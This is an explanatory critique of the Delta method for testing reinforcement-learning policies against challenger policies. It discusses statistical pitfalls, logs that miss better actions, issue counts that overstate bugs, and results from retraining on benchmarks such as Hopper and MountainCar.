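When nothing is random, the total reward that another policy earns from a state is a lower bound on the optimal value there. If that reward is higher than the tested policy's, the tested policy has a bug and falls short of optimal by at least the difference. One run of each policy is enough to show this, regardless of how the other policy was trained or how badly it does elsewhere. Both runs have to start from exactly the same simulator state, including anything the policies can't observe, and have the same time limit.

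The proof applies only to the reward the tester summed, so that reward must also be the right objective. He and colleagues use the training reward and treat its design as a separate problem. However, they define training with a discount factor but compare undiscounted totals, so their test doesn't quite measure the training objective. Suppose the tested policy earns 10 points after 10 steps, while the rival earns 11 after 30. With a discount factor of 0.99, these are worth 9.0 and 8.1, so the tested policy did better by the standard of its training, but Delta would still report an issue.

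Hopper's reward combines forward speed, staying upright and a penalty for effort. A challenger could win by hopping slightly faster with less room for error, even though an engineer might prefer the slower robot. Under the "must-have" objectives that Steinmetz and colleagues recommend, a challenger would win only if it stayed upright where the tested policy fell, so wins would be rarer but much harder to dismiss.

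When outcomes are random, a rival policy may win a single run by luck. He et al. therefore run each policy five times and use the Mann–Whitney test to check whether one set of results tends to rank above the other. On a version of Hopper with random wind gusts, Delta found 87.8 issues per session, against 32.4 for the best baseline.

This test reports a win about 5% of the time when there is no real difference, so false alarms add up over a long search. Ranking can also favour a rival with a lower average reward. For example, a rival that earns 12 points in nine runs out of ten but loses 100 in the tenth has a 59% chance of winning all five comparisons with a policy that always earns 10. A tester who cares about average reward should rerun each reported start many more times with new random draws and compare the averages.

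### What a loss leaves open

When the rival doesn't win, the optimal value may still be anywhere from the tested policy's value upwards, so the test hasn't narrowed the range. He et al. are wrong to write that a rival's failure to do better confirms that the tested policy is already near-optimal. Later in the same paper, they are more cautious, and correct, when they call their counts a lower bound on the real number of issues and note that a poorly trained rival may miss some.

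Delta's challenger is especially likely to miss a gap when the logs don't contain the better actions. The van takes 14 minutes on the ring road, but the route through town takes 8. If the van has never driven through town, its logs contain nothing about that route. BCQ and CQL are designed to avoid actions that the logs don't support, so the challenger will probably take the ring road too. The two policies then tie, and the comparison doesn't reveal the 6-minute gap. He et al. reply that thorough crash testing makes the logs diverse, but CureFuzz varies where the runs begin, and the tested policy still chooses every action.

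In Sokoban, saved versions exposed 6.1% of the unsolved states as bugs, while the earlier oracle confirmed 73.2%. Testing with only these rivals would have missed more than nine-tenths of the known bugs.

A challenger's loss can still be useful evidence if the tester knows how often the challenger wins when there really is a gap. MountainCar would be a good place to measure this because its state is just a position and a speed, so a program could compute near-optimal values. If the challenger detected 90% of the larger gaps, a run of losses would be somewhat reassuring in MountainCar, but not necessarily for a walking robot.

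To show that a policy is near-optimal, a tester needs an upper bound on the best possible score, which limits how far the policy can be from optimal. In CartPole, no run can earn more than 500 points, so a policy that scores 500 from a given starting state is optimal from that state, and the tester doesn't need to compare it with another policy.

### Counting wins and measuring them

Delta has a threshold δ, and reports an issue only if the challenger's lead exceeds it. He and colleagues set δ to zero in all their experiments, so a lead of any size counts. Their results for the imitation challenger suggest that many leads may be small:

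| Environment | Issues: BCQ challenger | Issues: imitation challenger | Regions containing a BCQ issue | Behaviour patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 106 | 79 | 81 | 25 |
| MountainCar | 3,752 | 1,243 | 58 | 3 |
| Acrobot | 5,450 | 2,900 | 467 | 131 |
| Hopper | 1,739 | 1,232 | 1,649 | 94 |
| Walker2D | 1,543 | 1,251 | 1,508 | 1,111 |

The imitation challenger is trained to copy the tested policy, so its wins presumably come from inaccuracies in the copy that happened to help. Yet in Walker2D it produced 81% as many issues as BCQ. In the two robot environments the reward varies continuously, so two slightly different runs almost never tie, and an imperfect copy will often score a fraction of a point higher. These wins count as bugs under the definition, but an engineer would gain little from fixing them. In MountainCar each step subtracts one point, so a winning challenger finishes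 at least one step sooner, in a run that typically takes about 130.

A separate problem is that many issues may be the same issue, as the last two columns show. The regions divide up the possible start states, and the 3,752 issues in MountainCar fall into only 58 of them. Each behaviour pattern is a group of similar runs of the tested policy, and the number of patterns depends heavily on how similar two runs must be to be grouped together. In Hopper, the strictest of three settings gives about 1,030 patterns, the middle one 94 and the loosest 57.

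A count of issues can also rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose one policy scores 0.1 points less than its rival from each of 1,000 start states, and another scores 500 points less from each of 10. The first has a hundred times as many issues, but it loses only 100 points in total, while the second loses 5,000. A tester who has run a policy and its rival from every start already knows the rival's lead at each one, so reporting the sizes requires no extra runs.

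The same question applies to the planning results. In Miconic, the combined oracle found a cheaper plan from 63% of the solved test states, but when Sievers and colleagues took the best plan from ten policies instead of one, the average cost fell by only about 3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the costs were measured from the normal start states and the bugs from fuzzed ones. Still, finding bugs in a large share of states doesn't have to mean large savings.

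Retraining provides further evidence of whether the issues matter. He and colleagues trained each tested policy further on the challenger's winning runs, using CQL, and average reward rose in all five environments. In Walker2D it rose by 12%, from 3,926 to 4,399. Some of the improvement may come from CQL itself. In MountainCar the retrained policy averaged −125.4, up from −129.8, but a CQL challenger trained only on the crash-search logs reached −126.6. In Walker2D the CQL challenger reached only 3,997, so most of the gain there must have come from something else, probably the winning runs.

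The retrained policies also crashed less. The retrained Hopper policy had 74% fewer failures from the start states where the original had failed. But when He and colleagues ran a new crash search against the retrained policy, they found only 31% fewer failures than in the first search.
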